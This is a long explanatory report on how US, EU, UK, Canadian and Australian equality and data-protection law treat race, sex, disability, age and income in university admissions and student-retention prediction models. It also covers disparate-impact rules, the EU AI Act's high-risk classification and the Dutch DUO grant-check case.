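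Colleges may still keep data on race to check their results, and the federal survey requires many of them to do so. The legal risk comes from how they respond to those checks. A college can justify removing a feature as a correction to the forecast if an audit shows that the feature predicts grades badly for one group. But if the audit shows only that too few students of one race got in, and the college adjusts the weights until more do, the audit could become the main evidence against it.

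## Does US law treat student support differently, and can unequal effects alone be unlawful?

US civil rights law covers tutoring and advising as well as admission, so it applies to a retention model even when the college means to help students. A college that gives race a weight in such a model takes a serious legal risk, whereas the law can require extra help for students with disabilities. A model that ignores protected attributes scores everyone by the same formula, but its results may still burden one group more than another. The Education Department stopped treating such unequal effects alone as race discrimination in July 2026, but some federal rules on sex, disability and age still cover them, as do the laws of several states.

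### Is an offer of help a benefit?

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids any programme with federal funding to deny people its benefits because of race, colour or national origin. A place on an adviser's list is a benefit in the ordinary sense of the word. In the Virginia course model, being Black lowered a student's predicted chance of passing from 50% to 43%. If a college offered tutoring to everyone below 45%, that student would get a tutor and a white student with the same record would not. Good intentions would not be enough to make this lawful, because the Supreme Court applies its strictest test to racial preferences whether they are meant to help or harm.

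The closest precedent is *Podberesky v. Kirwan* (1994), in which the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit struck down a University of Maryland scholarship for Black students only. The university had defended the scholarship partly by pointing to Black students' low retention and graduation rates, but the court ruled against it because it had not shown that its past discrimination caused those rates. A model that gives race one weight among fifty is much milder than a scholarship closed to everyone else. Still, the ruling suggests that a high leaving rate in one group won't justify a racial preference in student support.

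The case for treating support differently from admissions starts with the Supreme Court's point in 2023 that a preference for one applicant takes a place from another. An email reminder or an open workshop doesn't disadvantage other students, and a prediction used only to plan next year's budget doesn't change how any student is treated. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a civil rights group, argues in *From Brown to Harvard* that federal officials have read the ruling far too broadly, and it urges colleges to direct resources to students' needs.

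That argument works well for outreach that has no limit on the number of students. It is weaker for advising, where adding one student to a list of forty means removing another. When Bird and colleagues simulated a fairer list in Virginia, every Black student they added replaced a white student.

No court appears to have ruled on a retention model that uses race. A complaint could come from a white student who missed out on tutoring, or from a Black student whose adviser suggested an easier major because of the model's flag.

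### Federal guidance since 2025

In February 2025, the U.S. Department of Education also sent colleges a letter telling them to stop using racial preferences and stereotypes in a long list of activities, including "administrative support". That phrase would probably cover a retention model that used race. According to Jenner & Block's *US Department of Education Issues Dear Colleague Letter*, the department reversed the Biden administration's position by applying the 2023 ruling to campus programmes well beyond admissions.

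Cook (2026), a higher education lawyer, explains that the letter is no longer enforceable. But the judge who struck it down objected to how the department made the policy and to its effect on educators' speech, and did not decide whether a college may consider race when offering support. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Trump Administration Drops Appeal to Defend Dear Colleague Letter on DEI* (2026) notes that the department cited the letter in opening 51 investigations in a single day, and that some colleges later agreed to end programmes.

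The department can still enforce Title VI, and Higher Ed Dive reports that it intends to keep using the law against diversity programmes. Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues (2026) report in *Back to School* that the department was also planning a binding rule on "race-conscious educational programs or criteria" in August 2026, which they expected to cover every type of campus programme. A race-aware retention model would be an obvious target for such a rule.

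The Justice and Education Departments also withdrew seven civil rights documents in autumn 2026, including guidance on race-conscious admissions (The EDU Ledger, *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents*, 2026). On 3 December the Education Department rescinded 118 guidance documents (Knott, *ED Rescinds “Outdated” Guidance Docs*, 2026), which it called outdated, inconsistent or unnecessary. A college whose lawyers approved a support programme some years ago should check whether the guidance they relied on has since been withdrawn.

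### Support based on other attributes

Congress itself selects students for support by family background. Student Support Services, one of the federal TRIO programmes, pays colleges to tutor and advise undergraduates. At least two-thirds of the participants in each project must either have a disability or be both low-income and first-in-family, and the rest must meet at least one of those three descriptions. Race plays no part. (The McNair programme, which prepares students for doctoral study, also accepts students from groups underrepresented in graduate education, and a conservative youth organisation sued over that route in 2024.)

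A college can therefore use income and first-in-family status in a support model with little legal risk, unless it chose them to select by race. The Justice Department has called these criteria racial proxies in admissions. If it did the same for student support, a support programme would have a stronger defence than an admissions office, because a grant responds directly to low income and Congress uses the same criteria.

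A college can break disability law by treating all students alike. Section 504 and the Americans with Disabilities Act require colleges to make adjustments for individual students, such as extra exam time or a reduced course load, unless the change would fundamentally alter the programme or impose an undue burden. A college can't meet this duty with a risk score, because the process normally begins with a student's request, and two students with the same diagnosis may need different things. Colleges also have to be careful with disability data, because a student who tells the disability office about an illness to get more exam time has not agreed to let a vendor's model use that information. A college may not push disabled students into a separate service they don't want.

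Title IX exempts undergraduate admissions at private colleges, but the exemption ends once students enrol. A college that could consider sex when admitting students therefore generally can't give men and women with identical records different access to advising. One possible defence is that the Title IX regulations let a college take "affirmative action" to overcome conditions that have limited one sex's participation, even if the college never discriminated. An online university where men leave much more often than women could cite that provision for a men's mentoring scheme, although a public university would also have to satisfy the Constitution.

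The age regulations contain a similar permission, which helps programmes for adults returning to study. Using age inside a model is harder to defend, because the law allows age as a stand-in for another characteristic only where measuring that characteristic directly is impractical. A college that wants age to approximate working hours or childcare can ask students about those directly.

### Scoring, thresholds, training and auditing

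Colleges can use an attribute at four points, and the legal risk varies a good deal between them. The ratings below are for race and are inferences from how courts have reasoned about other programmes.

| Use | What happens | Do students with the same record get the same result? | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The model takes a current student's race as a feature | No | High |
| Group thresholds | The cutoff for a flag depends on race | No | Very high |
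| Training only | The software uses past students' race to set the weights, but not the current student's | Yes | Uncertain |
| Auditing | Staff compare the finished scores and outcomes by race | Yes | Low, until the college responds |

Separate thresholds for each race are the most vulnerable to legal challenge because they can't be defended as prediction. Two students with the same score can be treated differently solely because of their race. Including race as a feature in the model can be defended as a way to measure risk, but that defence conflicts with the Supreme Court's objection to judging individuals by racial patterns.

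Scholars see the most room for using race in a model's training. In their 2019 article, Kleinberg and colleagues separate the "trainer", which learns from past data, from the "screener", which scores each new person. They argue that if the law closely regulated the human choices behind an algorithm, it could be more permissive about the algorithm's access to race. But they called the legal result "not entirely clear", and they wrote four years before the Court's ruling against Harvard. Deborah Hellman, a law professor, argued in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that using race to decide how much other features should count need not be disparate treatment.

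The purpose of a training method probably matters as much as its timing. Pope and Sydnor's method removes racial information that other features have picked up, so a college can present it as making the model more race-neutral. Reweighting past records until each group has the same leaving rate is meant to change the results by race. A court could treat reweighting as a decision made because of its racial effect, even though the finished model doesn't use race as an input.

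Auditing is the safest use of protected attributes, and federal rules partly require it. Nixon Peabody (2026), a law firm, says colleges must still keep compliance data and give them to the Education Department on request. It adds that records of a neutral rule applied consistently can be a college's best defence against a claim of intentional discrimination. It is sensible to keep compliance data from the people who choose students because, in admissions, the Justice Department treats a reader's mere knowledge of an applicant's race as illegal use of it, according to Hartz and colleagues.

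Scholars disagree about what a college may do after an audit finds that its model produces unequal results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that the ruling might stop an organisation from correcting an algorithm after seeing unequal results, so designers should build in fairness beforehand. Pauline Kim replied the same year, in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, that New Haven erred by cancelling results that people had worked for, and that organisations may still revise an algorithm for future use.

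Kim's reading suits retention models well, because students don't study to be flagged, as the *Ricci* candidates studied for their test, and colleges refit these models regularly anyway. But *Ricci* also left employers a defence if they had strong evidence that keeping the test would make them liable for its unequal effects. Colleges now face little federal liability for unequal effects by race, so they have largely lost any defence based on it. If an audit finds disparities, the least risky response is to improve the predictions for everyone, for example by adding high school transcripts for first-term students.

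### How the disparate impact test works

Suppose a college uses a race-blind model to predict grades and offers honours scholarships to the top scorers. Twenty percent of white applicants qualify and 8% of Black applicants do. Under the Education Department's old Title VI regulations, an investigator could test the formula in three steps:

1. *Disparity.* The investigator identifies the criterion and shows that it burdens one racial group substantially more than others.
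2. *Justification.* The college shows that the criterion meets a real educational need, for example because the scores do predict grades there.
3. *Alternative.* The criterion is still unlawful if another would meet the need about as well with a smaller disparity.

Nixon Peabody says the college must prove that no better alternative existed, but courts have usually left it to the challenger to find one. Who bears this burden matters less for a statistical model than for most policies, because a challenger with the data could easily build thousands of versions of the scholarship formula, as Tang and colleagues did with a retention model.

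In 1999 a federal judge in Philadelphia applied the test to a similar formula, a National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) rule that combined school grades and test scores to decide which first-year athletes could compete in college sport. The judge accepted the NCAA's aim of raising graduation rates but found that it had not justified its test-score cutoff, which disproportionately excluded Black athletes. An appeals court reversed the decision because the regulations did not cover the NCAA, but it did not approve the cutoff.

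In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a challenge to Alabama's policy of giving driving tests only in English, the Supreme Court held that private individuals can't sue to enforce the Title VI regulations on unequal effects. Students can still sue over intentional discrimination, but after the ruling only a federal agency could act on effects alone.

### The end of the federal rule on racial effects

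In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to end disparate impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations on 10 December, and the U.S. Department of Education (2026) followed on 24 July 2026.

The Department of Justice gives two main legal reasons. The first is that Title VI itself forbids only intentional discrimination, so regulations that go further have no basis in the statute. The second is that the threat of liability pushes institutions to examine outcomes by race and adjust them, which the Constitution generally forbids. The scholarship example supports the second reason, because a college can't look for a version of its formula with a smaller racial gap without considering race.

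The U.S. Department of Education says its old rules let demographic data alone establish a violation. This overstates the formal test, which let a college defend an unequal result by justifying it. But Nixon Peabody acknowledges that, in practice, a disparity alone could lead to an investigation and a demand for changes.

Sixty civil rights and education groups condemned the July rule and called for the old provisions to return, according to National Center for Youth Law's *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule* (2026). The Department of Justice concedes that looking at effects can sometimes uncover subtle intentional discrimination, but says investigators may still use such data as evidence of intent. That helps only where someone meant to discriminate, not where a student is harmed by a formula that everyone adopted in good faith and nobody checked.

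It is hard to measure how much colleges' legal exposure has changed. The Department of Justice describes its enforcement since *Sandoval* as "minimal and sporadic", and it does not track which investigations rested on unequal effects alone. The Education Department's regulations mattered more to universities, but a student could never force the department to enforce them.

The two rules also removed a provision that race-aware support programmes could have cited. It had let institutions take race-conscious steps to overcome conditions that limited a group's participation, even if the institutions had not discriminated in the past. The Department of Justice believes the provision had long been unconstitutional.

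Both departments acted without first inviting public comment, and Nixon Peabody expects a court challenge to the July rule. Unless a challenge succeeds, a race-blind model with an unjustified racial effect is generally lawful under federal law. A college that learns of the effect from an audit and keeps the model has not discriminated intentionally if it keeps the model despite the effect rather than because of it.

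### Unequal effects by sex, disability and age

The July rule amended only the regulations on race, colour and national origin. Under the Title IX regulations, if an admissions test or criterion disproportionately burdens one sex, the college has to show that the test or criterion validly predicts success and that no alternative with a less unequal effect is available. The Section 504 regulations have a similar rule for disability, except that the government has to identify the alternative. The age regulations also cover actions with unequal effects, subject to the exception for reasonable factors other than age.

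An admissions model that marks applicants down for gaps in their schooling may lower the scores of people who were seriously ill. Under Section 504, the college would need evidence that such gaps predict how students do in its own programme. It would have trouble measuring the effect on disabled applicants, because it generally can't ask applicants whether they have a disability.

Federal enforcement of these rules is unlikely while the executive order stands, so private lawsuits matter more. The appeals courts disagree about whether disabled people can sue over unequal effects. The Ninth Circuit held that they can in *Payan v. Los Angeles Community College District* (2021), which two blind students brought over inaccessible course materials and websites. The Sixth Circuit had ruled the opposite way on Section 504 in 2019. A college in California is therefore at greater legal risk than one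 in Ohio if its model or software works badly for disabled students.

### State laws on automated decisions

Three states' AI and privacy rules might appear to fill the gap, but they do little about unequal effects at universities.

| State | In force | Who is covered | Treatment of unequal effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it | Developers and users of automated tools in education and other areas | Mainly disclosure duties |
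| California | Compliance due by 1 January 2027 | Larger for-profit businesses | Mainly notice, access and opt-out rights |
| Texas | 1 January 2026 | Developers and users of AI systems | Not enough alone to prove unlawful intent |

Colorado came closest to a general rule. Its 2024 AI Act would have required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unequal impact, in decisions about education. The state replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, describe a shift in focus from discrimination to transparency. Goodwin (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, notes that the new law no longer requires impact assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the start date depends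 on a pending challenge by the AI company x.AI.

The new Colorado law covers tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions, and Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026) lists predictions and recommendations among the covered outputs. An admissions score that sways a decision probably qualifies. A flag that only prompts an adviser to email a student may not, because the student isn't refused anything. The attorney general must issue rules on the required disclosures by 1 January 2027 (Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*).

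In September 2025, California's privacy agency adopted rules on automated decisions that cover admission to educational programmes, but only where software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. The underlying privacy law exempts government bodies and nonprofits, so the rules apply to large for-profit colleges but not to public universities or most private colleges. The Texas law, which the state's attorney general enforces, bars people from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Because the law requires intent, a vendor whose model doesn't use protected attributes but flags one group far too often would not violate it for that reason alone.

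The law firm Nixon Peabody names California, New York, Illinois, Massachusetts and Rhode Island among the states where colleges may still have obligations based on unequal effects under older state civil rights laws. In 2019, students and advocacy groups used California law to sue the University of California over the SAT, arguing that the test burdened applicants by race, wealth and disability. In 2020, a judge ordered the university to stop considering scores because applicants with disabilities could not get suitable test sittings during the pandemic. The university settled in 2021.

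In 2003, after *Sandoval*, Illinois passed a law that lets people sue state and local public bodies over criteria that have a discriminatory effect by race or gender. If an audit shows that an Illinois public university's scholarship formula produces a large and avoidable racial gap, keeping the formula could lead to a suit under state law, but choosing a replacement because it narrows the gap could lead to a federal investigation. The change would be easier to defend if the new formula also predicted grades better and the university's records showed that this was the reason for adopting it.

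## What do the laws of the European Union, the United Kingdom and other countries require?

In the EU and the UK, a university can break equality law by using a model that unintentionally disadvantages an ethnic group. It must justify a neutral rule that has unequal effects, a requirement that US federal agencies have dropped for race. European law also restricts the data a model can use, so a university may be allowed to favour a group but not to include group membership in a model. Household income and parental education are mostly unprotected, as in the United States.

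### Which education systems the EU calls high-risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems by their intended purpose. Its heaviest duties, short of a ban, fall on systems it calls *high-risk*. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current list, which includes four uses in education:

- deciding who gets access or admission, or assigning people to institutions
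- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education a person will receive or be able to access
- watching for cheating during tests

An admissions model that scores applicants is on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that it stays on the list even if a person makes the final decision. The Act exempts listed systems that do only minor work, such as converting transcripts into a standard format. But a system loses the exemption if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their likely performance.

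The EU's AI Act covers only AI, so it would not apply to formulas whose rules people wrote entirely by hand, such as Tokyo Medical University's secret formula. It is less clear whether the Act covers a logistic regression fitted to data on past students, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI suggest that some simple uses of regression fall outside that definition.

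### Whether a retention model is on the list

None of the four items mentions dropping out. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would exclude learning analytics platforms that track students' engagement and progress for teachers, because these generally don't make final decisions about a student's path. Its examples of high-risk systems include those that assign students to courses within a university, decide whether they advance to the next stage, or recommend a course level to staff, and software that uses family finances to decide scholarship eligibility.

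The same risk score could therefore fall in or out depending on what the university does with it. These ratings are inferences from the draft:

| Use of the score | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Showing lecturers which students have stopped taking part | No |
| Putting students on an adviser's contact list | Probably not |
| Deciding who is eligible for a grant | Probably |
| Recommending to staff that a student take a lower-level course | Yes |

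Retention scoring is almost always profiling, because it predicts how a person will behave. Profiling removes the exemptions for systems already on the high-risk list, but it doesn't make a model high-risk by itself.

The Commission's reasoning suits a flag that prompts a friendly email, but it is less convincing when students get an adviser's time only if they are on the list, because a student the model misses may never hear from anyone. The guidelines are also unfinished and will not bind courts. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

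However a system is classified, the Act bans using it to infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A university therefore can't estimate boredom from webcam images and feed it into a retention model.

### Duties, deadlines and data for checking bias

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The EU published that regulation on 24 July 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). For education, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's regulator, AKOS. A system already in use by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. But datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by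 2 August 2030 even without such a change. That deadline should apply to older systems at many public universities.

Once the duties apply, the developer must manage risks, document the model, examine its training data for bias, and design it so that people can oversee it. A university using the model must keep its logs, assign competent staff to oversee it, and tell students when it is used in decisions about them. Public universities must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it. A student can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. A university that builds its own model takes on the developer's duties too.

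EU data law restricts the use of data on students' ethnicity, which a developer needs to check a model for ethnic bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a new Article 4a, which lets developers of high-risk systems use such data exceptionally, when "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The original permission applied only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, were inadequate, and it required developers to delete the sensitive data afterwards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the amendment as an extension of this permission. The Commission had proposed extending it to organisations that use AI systems, which would help a university check a model it had bought.

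The permission covers checking and correcting a model, so it does not allow a university to score current students by ethnicity. It is also of little use where universities never record ethnicity.

### What data protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to retention models whether or not they are high-risk. It gives extra protection to *special categories* of data, which include racial or ethnic origin and health. Disability normally counts as health data. Sex, age, household income and parental education are ordinary personal data.

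A university may use special category data only under one of a few exceptions, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Consent is a weak basis if students fear they will lose support if they refuse. The rule can also cover attributes that are inferred. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a Lithuanian case, that publishing the name of an official's partner could count as processing data on sexual orientation, because readers could infer the official's orientation from it. A program that inferred ethnicity from surnames, as St George's did, would probably be processing ethnic data too. It is less clear how far this reasoning applies to a postcode that is merely correlated with ethnicity.

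The GDPR also limits the use of ordinary data, allowing a university to use only what it needs for its purpose. Yu and colleagues found that four attributes, including first-in-family status, added almost nothing to the accuracy of their models. A European university with similar results would struggle to justify using those attributes for prediction, though it might still need them to check for unfairness.

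The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions need a basis in a contract, a law or explicit consent. In 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An admissions score that staff nearly always follow could count as an automated decision for the same reason. A flag that leads to an offer of tutoring may not affect a student enough for the restriction to apply.

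These rules may change. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the EU is still considering a separate, wider proposal to amend its digital laws, and that negotiations are likely to last well into 2027.

### The Dutch student grant checks

EU law has banned race discrimination in education since 2000, including indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. EU law covers sex, age and disability in education less consistently, and national laws often go further.

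This applies to scoring systems such as the risk profile that the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used from 2012 to 2023. Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and the profile helped DUO choose which of them to investigate for falsely claiming to have moved out. It gave higher scores to vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents. It did not use nationality or ethnicity, but DUO checked students with a migration background disproportionately often.

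After journalists reported the pattern in 2023, an external inquiry and the Dutch data protection authority both found discrimination. DUO had not shown that its criteria predicted fraud well enough to justify their unequal effects. The government apologised in March 2024 and later set aside about €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

DUO's profile directed suspicion at students, so its errors did more harm than an unnecessary offer of tutoring would. But age, type of course and distance from home could plausibly appear in a retention model too. A university that used them would need evidence that they predict which of its own students leave, and would need to know how using them affects each ethnic group. Researchers auditing DUO had to get data on students' origins from the national statistics office, because DUO did not hold that data.

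### Reserved places in Sweden and extra points in Norway

Uppsala University reserved 30 of the 300 places on its law programme in autumn 2003 for applicants whose parents were both born abroad. Two women who were rejected had better grades than everyone admitted through the reserved places, and they sued. Sweden's Supreme Court, Högsta domstolen (2006), ruled in their favour, holding that Swedish law did not allow automatic ethnic preference for less qualified applicants. Each woman received 75,000 kronor (de Sieni, 2006, *Uppsala discriminated against Swedes*).

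The court interpreted a Swedish statute and did not decide whether EU law would have allowed the scheme. It also cited a government bill's finding that university attendance was more closely linked to parents' education than to parents' country of birth. On that evidence, a preference for first-in-family applicants would have better targeted the people underrepresented at Swedish universities, and it would not have been direct ethnic discrimination.

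Sweden later ruled out a milder preference. Kifinfo's *Sweden ends the use of preferential treatment* (2016) describes a lottery that the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences used to choose among equally qualified applicants to its veterinary programme. The lottery made men, who were in the minority, six times as likely as women to get a place, and only men got in. Forty-four women sued, two courts ruled that the lottery broke discrimination law, and each woman received 35,000 kronor.

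Norway's national admissions rules openly allow such preferences. A circular from the education ministry (Kunnskapsdepartementet), *F-01-25 Forskrift om opptak til høgare utdanning* (2025), lists the courses that give extra points to the underrepresented sex in 2026–27. For example, women get two points on many engineering courses in Trondheim, while men get one on professional psychology degrees and two on some nursing degrees. An applicant's grade average is multiplied by ten, so two points bring a woman with an average of 4.8 level with a man who averaged 5.0. The ministry allows the points only where other measures have failed.

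A new regulation takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces these points with quotas for both sexes on courses with a large imbalance. Universities had to apply to the ministry by March 2026 to use the quotas in the next admissions round.

Age affects Norwegian university admissions in two ways. Most courses reserve half their places for people with a first school diploma, who are generally 21 or younger. Applicants for the other places get extra points from the year they turn 24. Nydalen vgs' *Foreldremøte for Vg3 Samordna opptak* (2025), a school's slides for parents, describes a proposal to abolish age points from 2027–28. The Kunnskapsdepartementet's *Høyringsnotat* (2026) says that some of the old rules will continue until January 2028.

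Norway's rules also take ethnicity into account on a small scale. OsloMet, a university in Oslo, can reserve up to five journalism places for applicants from minority backgrounds. Several courses in northern Norway reserve places for people who speak Sami. This rewards a skill that graduates need in their professions, but it also favours an Indigenous group.

### Equality law in the United Kingdom

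The Equality Act 2010 covers England, Scotland and Wales, and applies both to admissions and to the services that students receive. It protects nine characteristics, including race, sex, disability and age, but social class is not one of them.

Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, good motives are no defence to direct discrimination, which can generally be justified as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim only if it is based on age. The Act allows universities to treat disabled people more favourably than others, and it requires reasonable adjustments for them.

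Using a proxy that matches a protected characteristic exactly counts as direct discrimination. In 1990 the House of Lords ruled against a council that let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The council had wanted to help pensioners, but the rule treated a man of 61 worse than a woman of 61 because of his sex. Most features in a retention model match a characteristic only loosely, so using them may be indirect discrimination instead.

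The British test for indirect discrimination is close to the EU's. The UK Supreme Court settled in 2017 that claimants don't have to explain why a rule disadvantages them. The case concerned a civil service promotion test that Black, Asian and older candidates failed more often for reasons nobody could identify. The ruling matters for complex models because students may be able to show a gap in results but not trace it to any feature.

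*Positive action* lets universities take proportionate steps to favour a protected group if they reasonably think that the group suffers a disadvantage, has particular needs or is underrepresented. Outreach and mentoring are common examples, and Cambridge offers scholarships for Black students. A separate rule lets employers use a protected characteristic to choose between equally qualified candidates, but it covers only jobs. A university would therefore take a serious legal risk if it set lower grade requirements for applicants of one race.

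Public universities must also have due regard to equality in everything they do. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of the training data confidential, but the police could not pass their duty on to a supplier. A British university could breach the same duty if it accepted a vendor's refusal to explain its model, like the refusal EAB requested at Massachusetts.

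### How British universities use social background

Many British universities make *contextual offers*, which require lower grades from applicants with disadvantaged backgrounds. A course that normally asks for AAA at A level might ask for ABB from an applicant who received free school meals, grew up in care, or lives in an area where few young people go to university. None of these circumstances is a protected characteristic, so the offers are lawful and universities can consider social class directly.

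Universities still have to watch for indirect discrimination. Young people in London go to university at high rates, so neighbourhood measures based on university participation miss many poor applicants there, including many from ethnic minorities. A university that relied on such a measure alone would have a weaker justification than one that also considered free school meals, which depend on the family's own income. But England widened eligibility for free school meals in September 2026, so future applicants with this marker will include some from better-off families than before, and a model fitted to earlier pupils would give the marker the wrong weight.

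### Data rules in the United Kingdom

UK data law began as a copy of the GDPR and keeps the same special categories. It expressly allows organisations to use data on ethnicity and health to monitor equality of opportunity, but not to make decisions about particular people. A university can therefore check whether a retention model more often misses Black students at risk of dropping out. To use ethnicity data to raise a Black student's risk score, it would need another legal basis, most likely the student's explicit consent. Data law can therefore block support that the rules on positive action would allow.

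The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules on significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. A university can now make these decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. It must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and offer a review by a person. This makes it easier to lawfully run an automated admissions system that uses grades and postcodes. The change doesn't help a system that uses ethnicity or disability, because the stricter limits still apply to decisions based on special category data.

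### Canada and Australia

Canadian law is more permissive than US law towards programmes for disadvantaged groups. The constitution's equality guarantee expressly protects them, and provincial human rights codes, which usually matter more for universities, contain similar provisions. The University of Toronto's medical school has an optional application stream for Black students. Its applicants must meet the same academic requirements as everyone else, and members of the Black community help to review their files. Quebec also bans discrimination based on "social condition", which can include income and level of education, so family background has some legal protection there.

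Since January 2024, Australia has required each university to have a policy for identifying and supporting students who may fail their subjects, and the government can seek fines for breaches. As part of the same change, Australia repealed a rule that had cut off government loans and subsidies for many students who failed more than half of their subjects. A review had found that this rule affected disadvantaged students most.

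The Australian duty does not require a statistical model or specify any features. A university could meet it with attendance records and early assignments. National standards separately require universities to monitor how groups of students progress, so universities need some personal data to check results even if they do not use those data in predictions. Federal law bans discrimination by race, sex, disability and age but allows special measures to promote equality. It does not generally ban discrimination based on low income.

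### One retention model under three sets of rules

Suppose a public university predicts which first-year students will not return. It flags the 10% at highest risk, and an adviser calls them to offer a limited number of tutoring places. The table compares how US federal law, EU law and UK law would likely apply.

| Question | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it use race as a feature? | Almost certainly not | Only with a data exception and a basis in equality law, both hard to find | Perhaps as positive action, probably with explicit consent |
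| Disability? | Yes, to help, if it respects confidentiality | Yes, to help, with a data exception | Yes, to help, with a data exception |
| Sex? | Hard to defend | Depends on national law | Only as positive action |
| Age? | Rarely | Depends on national law | Yes, if proportionate |
| Household income? | Yes, unless chosen to select by race | Yes, if needed and any ethnic effect is justified | Yes, if needed and any ethnic effect is justified |
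| Can a race-blind model have an unjustified racial effect? | Generally yes | No | No |
| Can it check results by race? | Yes | With a legal basis, if it has the data | Yes |

The model would probably not be high-risk under the EU's draft guidelines. If the university replaced tutoring with a grant, it probably would be.

The laws differ most when a model leaves race out but still serves one group badly, as Virginia's course model did. In the UK or the EU, Black students whom such a model missed could argue that it puts them at a disadvantage, and the university would have to justify using it. Its defence would be weak if it could have reduced the gap by adding better academic data. Under US federal law, the university would not have to fix the gap unless someone had intended it.

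Adding school transcripts to improve predictions for new students is a lawful remedy in all three systems if the university handles the data properly. Setting a lower threshold for Black students carries a serious legal risk in all three, though a British university could at least argue that it was proportionate positive action.

US and British law also differ on whether a university must check its model for bias. A public university in Britain probably breaches its equality duty just by never considering whether its model is biased, while US federal rules probably don't require a university to compare its flags by race.
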